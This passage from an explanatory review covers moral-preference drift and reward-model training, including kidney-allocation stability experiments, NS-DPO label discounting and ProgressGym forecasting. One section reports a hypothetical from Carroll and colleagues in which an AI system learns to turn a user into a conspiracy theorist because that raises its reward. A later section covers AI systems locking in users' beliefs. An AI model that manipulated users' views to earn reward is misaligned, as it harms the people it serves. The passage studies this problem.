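To tell these causes apart, a developer would have to give old and new annotators the same pairs of replies and the same instructions. If the two groups agree when they judge the old pairs in the same year, a later difference is more likely to reflect a real change of view.

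### What laboratories do not publish

Chang and colleagues complain that published accounts of this stage of training are thin, and that "the details a team would actually need are the least disclosed". To judge the age of the labels, a reader would need to know when annotators made them, how many old labels remained in the mixture, who the annotators were and when their instructions changed. No major laboratory is known to have published all of this for a current flagship model. Llama 2 is one of the better documented cases, but Meta numbered its weekly batches without giving their dates.

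No one appears to have matched a reward model's moral scores to a survey year, though the calculation would be simple. A tester would write pairs of replies that differ only in their moral position, such as whether gay relationships are acceptable, and have the reward model score them. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the average score difference into a predicted share of people who would choose the accepting reply. The tester could then look for the year in which Gallup found that share of respondents accepting gay relationships.

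The result would often be ambiguous. A score difference of 0.58 corresponds to 64%, which was Gallup's figure for gay relations in 2023, 2024 and 2025. It is also within the five-point margin of error of every reading from 2016 to 2021 and the 2026 reading. The reward model could therefore match almost any year of the past decade. Its scores would also depend on the annotators' instructions and the tone of the replies, so even a close match might be a coincidence.

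A subject on which opinion moved quickly in one direction would give a more precise date for a reward model. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 27 points between 2009 and 2018, so a prediction of 50% support would point to the early 2010s. But developers collected the labels used to train today's reward models after that rise, and American opinion has moved only a few points since.

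## A kidney-allocation experiment: how much moral judgments vary within two weeks

A developer who finds that labels from 2026 differ from labels from 2022 also needs to know how often the same people contradict themselves within a few days, which is too short a time for public morals to change. *Moral Change or Noise?*, by Vijay Keswani of Duke University and colleagues, describes an experiment on who should receive a donated kidney that gives an estimate. The paper appeared in the proceedings of an AI conference in March 2026.

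### Sixty choices a session

The researchers recruited participants online and asked them to choose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient: years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, chance of rejecting the kidney, hours a week the patient could work afterwards, weight, drinking before the diagnosis, and past violent crimes.

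Participants completed up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. The computer generated most comparisons at random, but six cases appeared twice in every session, so someone who finished all five sessions saw each of these cases ten times. The order of the facts and the patients' positions on the screen changed each time, which made the cases hard to recognise.

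Seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient in the two easiest repeated cases, while four facts favoured each patient in the two hardest. In one hard case, patient A had waited longer, could work more hours, and had a normal weight and no criminal record, while patient B had two convictions for serious crimes. But B had four children and A had two, and B would gain 15 years of life instead of 10, did not drink and was slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

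Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks. Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Of those, 132 finished all five sessions, which took a little over eight days on average.

### Two measures of stability

Response stability measures how consistently a participant answers one repeated case:

response stability = times the participant chose their usual patient / times they saw the case

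Suppose a participant, Nadia, sees the hard case above ten times and chooses A eight times and B twice. Her response stability is 0.8, meaning she departed from her usual answer 20% of the time. If she chose her usual patient 10, 10, 9, 7 and 6 times out of ten in the other five cases, her average stability over all six would be 0.83.

With a departure rate of 20%, two answers from the same person conflict more than 20% of the time. Nadia's ten answers form 45 pairs, and 16 of those pairs conflict. If someone had asked her only twice, her second answer would have contradicted her first about 36% of the time. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but choosing by coin toss would average 0.62 over ten showings and 0.66 over six, because one patient usually comes out ahead by chance.

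Model stability measures whether a participant's reasoning stays the same, as far as their choices reveal it. For each session, the researchers fitted a logistic model to the participant's 60 answers, which estimates how much weight each of the eight facts carried. They then had the models from two sessions choose between patients in 10,000 random comparisons and calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

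If Nadia's models from Monday and Wednesday agreed on 85% of the comparisons, and chance alone would give 50%, her model stability would be 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7.

### Harder cases and longer gaps

On average, participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Their answers were much steadier on easy cases and less stable if they weighed many facts or took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than random noise.

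Noise would also produce most of this pattern. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person's answer flips more often when their scores for the two patients are closer, even if their values don't change. The researchers also estimated each case's difficulty from the participant's own answers. Erratic answers make every case look close, so the method itself creates part of the link between difficulty and instability. The link between slow answers and instability is harder to attribute to carelessness, because people who click without reading usually answer quickly.

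Agreement between a participant's models fell as the time between sessions grew, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.12, which accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation. The text mistakenly describes the correlation as positive, while the caption of the accompanying figure correctly describes it as negative.

The correlation is still some of the best evidence of real change in the experiment. If participants had only wavered around fixed values, their models should have matched as closely after eight days as after two. Kiley and Vaisey used the same reasoning to look for persistence over years. But the correlation pools all participants, and those who left long gaps between sessions may have been less consistent to begin with.

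### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated cases | Models from different sessions | People | Suggested mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stable | stable | 147 | relied more and more on the fact they cared about most |
| stable | unstable | 49 | did the same, but weighed more facts at the start |
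| unstable | stable | 55 | weighed many facts throughout, with little change |
| unstable | unstable | 153 | weighed many facts and kept changing their importance |

A median split labels about half the participants unstable no matter how consistent they are overall, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is.

The evidence is stronger for simplification in the first two groups than for shifting priorities in the last. In the first two groups, the weights in participants' models became more concentrated from session to session. For the last group, the researchers added up the differences between each session's weights and the next. This total cannot fall, so its strong correlation with session number (0.74) is partly a result of how it was calculated. Each model is also based on only 60 answers, so a participant who answered erratically would appear to have new priorities every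 session, even if their values had never changed. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that the last group answered faster than the group with unstable answers but stable models.

### Predicting later answers

The researchers also trained AI models to predict the choices. When they trained a separate Bradley-Terry model on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When they instead fine-tuned GPT-2 on half of everyone's answers, pooled, the gap was only 5 points, but predictions were worse for all four groups. Reward models also pool many people's choices, so the smaller gap is probably the better guide to how they would perform.

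Part of either gap would exist even if the AI had learned a person's values perfectly. If Nadia chooses A 80% of the time, the best prediction is always A, which will be wrong 20% of the time.

Errors also grew with distance from the training session when the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on the later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, the rise in error rate was significant after training on the first, third or fourth session, and just short of significant after training on the second (p = 0.06). The rise was small. In a regression in the appendix, each doubling of the distance from the first session added about one point or less to the error rate, whereas the error rates of the groups stable and unstable on both measures started about ten points apart.

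Changing values would produce this trend, but so would growing boredom, because careless answers in later sessions would be harder to predict with a model trained on earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues tested models only on later sessions. Training on the last session and testing on earlier ones, back to the first, would help separate the two explanations. Errors would grow with distance if values had drifted and shrink if people had become careless.

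### A floor of noise

Social change can't explain this instability. Even at the pre-2022 pace of change in attitudes toward gay relations, public opinion would move only about 0.03 points in eight days. The experiment gives a noise floor, the amount of disagreement to expect between two rounds of labels from the same people when public attitudes haven't changed.

Individual wavering cancels out across many annotators only if opinion is evenly split. Otherwise it pulls the result towards 50%. If a share p of annotators really prefers one reply and each annotator gives the opposite answer with probability e, then

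observed share = p + e × (1 − 2p)

If p is 71%, the observed share is 68.5% when e is 6% and 62.6% when e is 20%. A developer could therefore record a six-point fall when nobody had changed their mind, just because the second batch of labels contained harder comparisons. That fall would be two-thirds as large as the one Gallup recorded on gay relations between 2022 and 2026.

The 6% to 20% range may not apply to other moral questions. The researchers chose the repeated cases from 17 candidates in a pilot study, partly because they drew a wide range of disagreement. People probably answer more consistently when asked whether gay relations are acceptable, a question many settled long ago, than when weighing nine years on a waiting list against two extra children. However, the analysis excluded everyone who failed the attention checks or dropped out early, and those people may have been less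 consistent. Keswani and colleagues also note that their participants were lay people judging hypothetical patients, and that medical professionals might decide differently.

An earlier kidney experiment gave a similar figure. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler and others, 2024) found that people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult. Each of its studies had fewer than 50 participants, so the larger experiment makes the estimate more reliable. The larger experiment isn't an independent check, however, because five of the seven researchers worked on both.

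Ordinary preference labels seem to be about as unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The 32% conflict rate is close to Nadia's 36% on a hard kidney case, though with ten people it could easily be off by ten points. People repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The replies differed in how much they drew on the user's personal information, which is seldom a moral matter.

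*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks, much longer than either kidney experiment. In seven surveys, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to helping others at personal cost. They also named an event they were planning, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events that took place, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

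The events may not have caused those changes. Li and colleagues left out cancelled and delayed events when they calculated the figure, so it has no comparison group, and some ratings would have changed anyway. Comparing events that went ahead with those that were cancelled or delayed would show how much of the change was noise, and the published data record which events went ahead. Nearly all the participants were under 40, so the sample would be a poor guide to the public. But 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, so they closely match the people who produce preference labels.

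### Legitimate and arbitrary change

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral judgments, which come from reflection, new information or newly adopted values. They argue it should ignore arbitrary changes caused by factors such as tiredness, wandering attention or the time of day.

This distinction concerns why a judgment changes, whereas the distinction between lasting change and opinion swings concerns how long the change lasts. Someone might change their mind after careful thought and change it back a year later after more thought, or fall into a lazy habit of judging every patient by age and keep it for life. Repeating a question can reveal how long a change lasts, but not whether the person had a good reason for it.

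The people who relied on fewer and fewer facts are the clearest example. They may have been tired and considered only the fact that mattered most to them because it was quicker. In that case their early answers, given when they weighed everything, are the better guide. Or they may have worked out what they believed by making hundreds of choices, in which case their later answers are better. Both explanations predict the same choices, so we can't tell which is right from a record of choices, however long.

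Participants' own accounts of their decisions don't settle it either. After the fifth session, they rated how much each fact had influenced them. Those with stable answers used few facts but rated others as influential, so their ratings differed most from their choices. They may have cared about facts they had become too tired to use, or not have known how they decided.

The design allows a partial test of whether the instability is arbitrary or legitimate change. Each repeated case appeared twice within a 22-minute session as well as across sessions, but the measure of response stability combines the two. If people contradicted themselves as often within a session as between sessions a week apart, most of the instability would be arbitrary. Any additional contradictions between sessions could reflect legitimate change, but they could also come from day-to-day differences in mood.

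Ghafouri and colleagues tried to infer why people's ratings varied by looking at the material being judged. They took 44 cases in which someone had given the same chatbot reply ratings at least 15 points apart, and judged that 25 reflected no real opinion. One person had rated an ordinary greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They attributed another 14 cases to opinions formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task, and only one to a genuine but unsettled view. This sorting depends on the researchers' reading of the content, and it would be little help with the kidney cases, where the questions are all of the same kind.

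Asking people for their reasons works better. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, eight people spent two weeks using a browser extension that asked them to rate chatbot conversations and then rate them again, on average 44 hours later. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 fell. Participants gave some of the reasons in interviews. One had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy until a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. That is a legitimate reason to change a rating, and a developer who knew it would keep only the later one.

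Most of those conversations were about homework, and eight people are too few to show how often such changes happen. The questioning also changed some judgments. Another participant said the repeated surveys had made them notice how readily the chatbot agreed with them, and they trusted its praise less afterwards.

How a developer should train on the labels also depends on why people's choices changed. Keswani and colleagues suggest that giving recent choices more weight may suit legitimate changes, while error-tolerant training methods suit random wavering. If people had only been wavering, giving recent labels more weight would reduce accuracy, because the older labels would be just as good.

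## Training on dated preferences: discounting old labels and extrapolating trends

A developer who wants to give recent choices more weight needs a date on every label and a rule for how quickly labels lose weight as they age. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a rule. Its method, non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), needs no separate reward model because it is a variant of DPO. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) goes further by using dated preferences to forecast later ones, then training on the forecast.

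### The Bradley-Terry model with a date

In the standard Bradley-Terry model, each reply has one score. In the dated version, the score also depends on the time step t in which someone judges the reply:

P(a preferred to b at step t) = sigmoid(r(a, t) − r(b, t))

A step can be a week, a month or a year. Son and colleagues call the present step T, and they want the scores that apply at T. For each label, the training algorithm computes the usual penalty as if the annotator had made the choice today, then multiplies it by a weight that shrinks with the label's age:

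weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Labels from the most recent completed step get a weight of 1, labels from the step before get a weight of γ, and so on. As γ approaches 1, the weights become more equal and the method approaches ordinary DPO.

A label's weight halves every log(0.5) / log(γ) steps. For a γ of 0.95, which Son and colleagues used in several experiments, the half-life is about 13.5 steps.

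That half-life is counted in steps, so it has no fixed length in calendar time until the developer decides how long a step is. In the earlier example, 71 of 100 annotators preferred the broader definition of a family in 2022 and 62 of 100 did in 2026. The broader reply was ahead by 0.69 when the labels were pooled and by 0.49 on the 2026 labels alone.

| Length of a step | Half-life at γ = 0.95 | Weight of a 2022 label | Score difference |
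| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 13.5 years | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| One month | 13.5 months | 0.09 | 0.52 |

With yearly steps, discounting changes almost nothing. With monthly steps, the 2022 labels hardly count.

NS-DPO scores replies with the language model itself. A reply's score depends on how much more likely the model is to write it than the version from which training started. The same discount weights would work for a separate reward model, but Son and colleagues tested only NS-DPO.

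### How fast to forget

Son and colleagues split the error of a discounted model into learning error, which comes from having a limited number of labels, and tracking error, which comes from labels that describe earlier preferences. A smaller γ reduces tracking error but increases learning error, because older labels count for less. If every step has the same number of labels, 100 steps at a γ of 0.95 give only about as much precision as 39 equally weighted steps.

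They balance the two with this rule:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

Here d is the number of parameters, T is the number of time steps, and B is the total drift allowed, measured by adding up how far the best parameters move from each step to the next. More drift gives a smaller γ and so a shorter memory.

One of the paper's experiments, with eight parameters and 100 steps of data, shows how the rule works. The true preferences stay fixed for 33 steps, move gradually to a new position over the next 33, then stay there. The parameters travel a total distance of about 3.14, so the rule gives a discount factor of 1 − √(3.14 / (8 × 101)), or about 0.94. At that rate, a label loses half its weight in about 11 steps.

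Their theorem limits how much expected reward the trained model can lose compared with the best model for present preferences. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the loss is very likely to be at most

d × √B / n^(1/4)

where n is the number of labels. Doubling the drift raises this limit by about 41%. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many labels, whereas the usual limits for preferences that never change need only four times as many.

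The theorem also assumes that labels arrive at a roughly steady rate, so a larger dataset covers a longer history. If preferences keep moving at a steady rate, B grows as fast as n, and the limit rises as data accumulates. The limit falls only if B grows more slowly than the square root of n.

The rule is hard to apply in practice because a developer has to know B in advance and the theorem covers only models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. Son and colleagues did not report using the rule to set γ in their language-model tests.

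### Tests on simulated drift

All the drift in these tests was simulated. In the eight-parameter experiment, Son and colleagues generated 20 comparisons per step and measured how often the trained model picked the preferred option at step 101. Ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO picked the preferred option more than 80% of the time for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, or half-lives of 1 to 23 steps.

They also tried a sliding window, which drops all labels older than a certain age. It worked best at 33 steps, one step shorter than the last stable period. Wider windows included labels that conflicted with the new preferences, and a 10-step window slowed training. Discounting was less sensitive to its setting, which matters because a developer won't know when the last stable period began.

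The tests on language models used a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. To test gradual change, Son and colleagues used survey questions on global issues, with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. The labels followed American opinion for the first 33 steps, moved gradually to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion over the next 33, and stayed there. At the final step, NS-DPO predicted the preferred answer more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO and 50% for guessing. Adding the date to each request, so that the model could learn the pattern itself, made no meaningful difference.

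Ordinary DPO put a third of the total weight on the last 33 steps. NS-DPO with a γ of 0.95 put 82% on those steps and less than 3% on the purely American ones.

The simulated change was large, because Son and colleagues kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. At its pre-2022 pace of 1.5 points a year, American acceptance of gay relations would take 13 years to change that much. To match that pace, each step of the simulation would have to represent about five months, and most moral attitudes change much more slowly.

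To simulate a sudden change in preferences, the NS-DPO experiments used one reward model to label the data up to a switch point and another to label the rest. The experiments varied the date of the switch and the share of pairs on which the two models disagreed. When the disagreement was large and the switch was recent, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than methods without discounting. When the models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, the methods did about equally well.

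In a third set of tests, Son and colleagues relabelled the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset so that the early labels rewarded helpfulness and the later ones rewarded safety. When the change was gradual, NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by more than 10 points. But they calculated γ from the date of the switch, which they knew because they had chosen it. A developer with real data would have to find that date first. If the logarithm in their formula is the natural one, a switch at step 66 gives a γ of about 0.86, which gives every label from before the switch less than 1% of the newest labels' weight.

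NS-DPO also matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift, and Son and colleagues conclude that discounting does no harm when drift is too small to matter. However, the labels in that test came from a single reward model, which always labels the same comparison the same way. Human annotators contradict themselves, so the precision lost by discounting would probably do more harm with human labels.

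The accuracy figures measure whether training raised the probability of the preferred reply more than that of the other one, so a model can score well and still favour the old view in what it writes. *Value Drifts* (2025) gives a reason to think this happens. It tracked the positions that language models took on subjects such as abortion through training with three preference-based methods, including DPO. Preference training on HH-RLHF and another popular dataset hardly changed the positions the models took after the earlier supervised stage, in which a model learns to imitate example replies.

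Son and colleagues discounted old labels only in the DPO stage. In the supervised stage, they trained the model on the dataset's preferred replies without weighting them by age. If moral positions mostly form in that stage, a developer would need to discount old examples there too.

Tests on real changes of mind would need dated judgments from the same people. *Moral Change or Noise?* includes such judgments about kidney allocation, but they cover only about eight days.

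### Swings count as drift

The total drift B is the sum of all changes, up or down. The share of Americans who told Gallup that the country's moral values were getting better rose from 14% to 29% between 2024 and 2025, then fell to 15% in 2026. The net change is one point, but B is 15 + 14 = 29 points.

The rule therefore discounts old labels faster when opinion swings. If percentage points stand in for distances between parameters, 1 − γ would be about √29, or 5.4, times as large for this question as for one that had simply risen from 14% to 15%, and the half-life would be about a fifth as long.

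The same thing happens in the eight-parameter experiment if the preferences turn to the new position and then back. B doubles and the half-life falls from about 11 steps to 7.5. But the preferences end where they began, so the oldest labels are correct and a long memory would be better.

Discounting also makes the model respond more to recent swings in opinion. Suppose a developer had collected the same number of labels in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the shares choosing an optimistic reply had matched Gallup's figures of 12%, 14% and 29%. Equal weights would give an average of 18%, while a one-year half-life, applied in yearly steps, would give 22%. The optimism faded, so the model without discounting would have been closer to public opinion in 2026, though the discounted model would have been closer if the optimism had lasted.

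NS-DPO targets preferences at step T, so if T falls at the peak of a swing, it targets the peak. This follows from the method's objective, not from an error in the mathematics.

Over a long record, swings account for most of B. A lasting rise in acceptance can add at most 100 points, because no share can go above 100%, but swings can add to the total indefinitely. Sampling error adds to it too. With Gallup's five-point margin of error, the expected total from adding up the sizes of the yearly changes in acceptance of gay relations from 2001 to 2022 is about 65 points, although acceptance rose by only 31.

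The half-life from this rule also depends on how finely the developer divides time. Suppose a dataset covers ten years and B / d is 0.1. With ten yearly steps, γ is 0.90 and the half-life is 6.6 years. With 120 monthly steps, γ is 0.97 and the half-life is about two years, although the labels and the drift are the same. Monthly steps would also capture short swings that yearly steps miss, which would raise B and shorten the half-life further. The theorem can't give a definite half-life in months because it describes only how the error scales with these quantities, and multiplying 1 − γ by a constant doesn't change that scaling.

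Another problem is that a single γ applies to every subject. Opinion on extramarital affairs has hardly changed since 2001, so old labels on that subject are still valid, but a γ chosen for subjects where opinion changes faster would give most of them very little weight.

The newest label is not always the best informed. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* argues that developers usually collect judgments before people know how the advice turned out, so discounting old labels favours the most recent first impressions.

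Son and colleagues mention an untested extension that could help with swings. The method could aim at a past time step and discount labels by their distance from it in either direction. A developer who waited a year could then aim at the previous year and average the labels from before and after it, which would flatten a short peak, but the model would always be at least a year behind a lasting change.

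### Nine centuries of text

Discounting old labels can at best bring a model up to the present, and its labels start to age again as soon as training ends. Qiu and colleagues want models to anticipate moral change. They argue that people's present values contain blind spots, which AI systems trained on those values could reinforce, as earlier writers on value lock-in also feared. They propose progress alignment, which means learning from history how moral values change.

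ProgressGym contains 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers, laws and speeches, almost all of it in English. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, Qiu and colleagues trained two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on that century's text. Each model stands in for the people of its century. The larger 13th-century model's answer to a question about God and the King was that God rules over all creation, including the King, while the 21st-century model's answer was that it depends on culture and religion.

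Qiu and colleagues compared the models' values by asking each model 5,104 questions and summarising its answers as 19 numbers. The numbers cover basic moral rules, such as not deceiving people, concerns such as loyalty and fairness, and general views of the world. The similarity between two models is the cosine of the angle between their sets of numbers, treated as vectors, and is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

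The benchmark has three tasks, in which an AI model moves through the centuries:

- **Follow**: the AI model should match the values of the current century.
- **Predict**: the AI model should also match the values of later centuries.
- **Co-evolve**: the AI model influences the stand-in for the public, which learns from the AI's replies as well as from the next century's model. The score depends on how close the stand-in comes to the values of later centuries.

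### Following against forecasting

The simplest method, "lifelong" alignment, retrains the AI model each century on that century's preferences and makes no forecast. Qiu and colleagues compared it with two forecasting methods. One draws a straight line through the preferences of the last two centuries and extends it one century. The other fits a curve through those of the last three and extends it two centuries.

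These forecasts are calculated separately for each pair of replies. Suppose the 17th-century model preferred reply b, recorded as −1, and the 18th-century model preferred reply a, recorded as +1. Extending a straight line through these two values gives +3 for the 19th century, so the training data includes three copies of the pair, each labeled as preferring a. Qiu and colleagues cap the number of copies at five.

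Each method can continue from the previous century's AI model or restart from the original one. For the first two tasks, the table shows the better of the two results.

| Method | Follow (max. 8), RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict (max. 45), RLHF | Predict, DPO | Co-evolve (max. 45), RLHF | Co-evolve, DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifelong, no forecast | 4.3 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 38.6 | 36.7 |
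| Straight line, one century ahead | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 31.3 | failed | 36.5 |
| Curve, two centuries ahead | 6.8 | 6.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 | failed | 39.0 |

With DPO, forecasting slightly lowered scores on the prediction task. With RLHF, the curve did best on both the following and prediction tasks, but repeated retraining sometimes left the AI model unable to follow instructions, and each such round scored zero. The RLHF scores therefore partly measure how likely each method was to break the model. Both forecasting methods failed completely with RLHF on the co-evolving task.

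Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and far from conclusive. They also found that some basic moral views were similar across all nine centuries, so a model that never changes might score well too. The comparison doesn't include such a model, which makes it hard to tell how much of a score of 7 out of 8 comes from following moral change.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the historical models also have only a limited ability to reflect historical changes in values. Each began as a Llama 3 model already trained on modern text, and another modern language model had cleaned the historical sources and put older English into modern English. Some of the similarity between centuries may come from this shared modern material.

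### A past trend need not continue

In Qiu and colleagues' own data, the prominence of religion in their texts peaks in the 16th century and falls sharply after the 17th, so a forecast based on the earlier rise would have wrongly predicted further growth. They write that values may recur or shift drastically. More recently, a line fitted to American acceptance of gay relations up to 2022 would have overestimated acceptance in 2026 by 15 points.

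ProgressGym's time steps are far too long to test whether forecasting works over the months or years between reward model updates. Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls rose from 27% to 71% in 26 years, well within a single step.

With shorter steps, sampling error becomes a serious problem because extending a line magnifies it. The straight-line forecast is twice the last reading minus the one before it, so if each reading has a margin of error of five points, the forecast has a margin of about 11. For a curve through three readings, extended two steps, the margin is about 52 points, which makes the forecast useless. Fitting a line to many years of polls would reduce the error, but the forecast would take longer to reflect the end of a trend.

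Forecasting also requires the same pairs of replies at every date, so it doesn't work for moral questions that nobody has asked before. Qiu and colleagues consider this a basic difficulty, since new moral concepts seem to have contributed greatly to past progress. They suggest that AI systems could instead help with moral reasoning, which might produce new ideas as well as extend old trends.

Training on forecasts is also open to a moral objection, because a lasting change in attitudes need not be an improvement. Qiu and colleagues say that they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but their measure of progress gives higher scores to values closer to those of later centuries, whatever those values are. A developer who trained on forecasts would be choosing to push users in a direction that most of them had not yet accepted.

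### Models that change the opinions they learn from

So far, opinion has changed on its own, and the model has had to be updated to match. But if language models change what people think, new labels partly reflect the models' earlier influence.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical user called Bob. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates them at first, so the system loses 100 points of reward the first time it shows him one. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns 100 points. If the system is rewarded according to Bob's views at each moment, the best policy over more than two steps is to convert him and keep showing him conspiracy theories.

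Rewarding the system according to Bob's initial views avoids this if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, the system will keep showing them to him and may prevent him from changing his mind, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". They compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change and found a flaw in each. Some encouraged unwanted influence, while others were so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action.

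Developers face a similar choice when they decide how often to update a reward model. A reward model that is never updated resembles the system that follows Bob's initial views, while frequent updating with strong discounting of old labels comes closer to rewarding his current ones. The comparison is loose, because developers normally train against a fixed reward model and the language model is not rewarded for shifting the next round of labels. Training on user feedback over long conversations would give it a more direct incentive to change users' views.

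Opinion could shift even without any such incentive. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who each estimate a quantity from their own noisy observations. They share their beliefs with an AI, which combines them and reports back. Nobody realises that the AI's answer already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence again each round.

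Whether the group settles on a false belief depends on how much people and the AI trust each other. With N − 1 people and one AI, this happens when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ is the weight that each person gives to the AI's. For 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. With millions of users, tiny weights would do, but the paper notes that people tend to trust each source less as the group grows. The model also assumes that there is a true answer, which not everyone would accept for moral questions.

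In the paper's simulation, 100 language-model agents repeatedly consulted an AI authority about political and social topics, and their views converged. This is weak evidence about people, because the agents were instructed to treat the authority as an expert and update their beliefs. The paper also examines records of real chatbot conversations. The variety of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower, though in some cases it increased. But what people ask about can change without their moral views changing, and new versions may attract different users.

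The co-evolving task in ProgressGym was an earlier test of whether a training method could limit the loop in which an AI model and people's values influence each other. With DPO, the curve forecast scored 2.3 points higher than lifelong alignment, out of a possible 45. Qiu and colleagues argue that forecasting avoids lock-in because the AI model learns what people's values would have become without its influence. That holds only if the forecast uses data from before the influence began.

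Refreshing labels would not necessarily limit a model's influence on public opinion. Suppose that annotators are always five points more accepting of some behaviour than the public, that the model matches the annotators, and that public opinion closes a tenth of its gap with the model each year. If the developer never updates the model, public opinion moves five points at most. If the developer updates it continually, the gap stays at five points because the annotators move with the public, and acceptance rises by half a point a year for as long as the updates continue. Extrapolating this trend in training would widen the gap and speed up the rise.

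If chatbots raised support for a view by half a point a year, the rise would look like cohort replacement in national polls and take just as long to detect. Researchers could detect the influence sooner with a panel survey that recorded how much each person used chatbots, because it would show whether heavy users' answers were moving towards the models' answers faster than other people's.

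## What refresh schedule could separate lasting change from short swings

A developer who collects labels every week may still learn nothing about whether public morals have changed, because moral change is far too slow to show up between weekly batches. Weekly batches work well for correcting the reward model for output shift, since they cover the replies that the latest language model writes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls preference data "on-policy" if it comes from the current family of models, and weekly collection easily meets that standard.

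Suppose a developer puts the same moral question in two consecutive weekly batches while opinion rises by 1.5 points a year, or about 0.03 points a week. If the share is near 50% and each batch has n independent labels, the difference between the batches stands out from sampling error, at the usual 95% level, when it exceeds

1.96 × √(0.5 / n)

Setting this equal to a week's change gives an n of about 23 million independent labels, each from a different person. Meta's 14 weekly batches for Llama 2 held 1.4 million labels in total, across all subjects.

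The number needed falls with the square of the waiting time. The table gives calculated figures for the same trend.

| Time between batches | Change in opinion | Labels needed in each batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 0.03 points | 23 million |
| Three months | 0.4 points | 137,000 |
| One year | 1.5 points | 8,500 |
| Two years | 3 points | 2,100 |
| Three years | 4.5 points | 950 |

Even with these batches, the developer would detect the change only about half the time. Most attitudes also move more slowly than 1.5 points a year. Across 504 attitude questions in the General Social Survey, Rosenfeld found an average change of 0.34 points a year up to 2018. At that speed, two weekly batches would need about 450 million labels each, more than one for every person in the United States. If annotators also gave the opposite of their real view 20% of the time, a shift in opinion would appear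 in the labels at 60% of its true size, and the developer would need 2.8 times as many labels to detect it.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes societies as changing their values over years, decades or even centuries. A refresh schedule for moral labels has to work at the shorter end of that range, where lasting change can be hard to distinguish from opinion swings that last months or a year or two.

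### The lag behind a trend and the error from a swing

Son and colleagues build a discount into training that gives older labels less weight, which leaves a developer one setting to choose, the half-life of that weight. A shorter half-life keeps the model closer to a moving trend but lets in more of the short swings. If labels arrive at a steady rate, simple formulas give both the lag behind the trend and the error from the swings.

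Let h be the half-life in years. A label's weight shrinks at a constant rate of ln 2 / h a year, and the average age under such weights is one divided by that rate, h / ln 2, or about 1.44 times the half-life. If opinion moves v points a year, a label made a years ago is v × a points out of date. The weighted average of all the labels is therefore behind by

lag = v × h / ln 2

Forecasters have long used this result. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, explains that a smoothed forecast lags behind a trend or turning point by the average age of the data it averages. In a worked example from NIST, the US standards agency, a series climbs from 6.4 to 22.4 over ten readings, but the smoothed value, with a half-life of just under two readings, reaches only 15.4 by the end.

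Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, derive the same formula in a different way, by considering a personal AI assistant that keeps a running average of its user's values. When the user's values drift steadily, the gap between them and the average settles at the speed of drift divided by the assistant's learning rate, which is the share of the gap it closes at each step.

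For a swing, suppose opinion jumps S points above its lasting level, stays there for D years and then drops back. Just before it drops, the labels made during the swing hold a share 1 − 2^(−D/h) of all the weight, so the model is wrong by

swing error = S × (1 − 2^(−D/h))

The next table applies both formulas to a trend of 1.5 points a year and to a 15-point swing that lasts one year. The swing is as large as the 2025 jump in the share of Americans who thought the country's moral values were improving.

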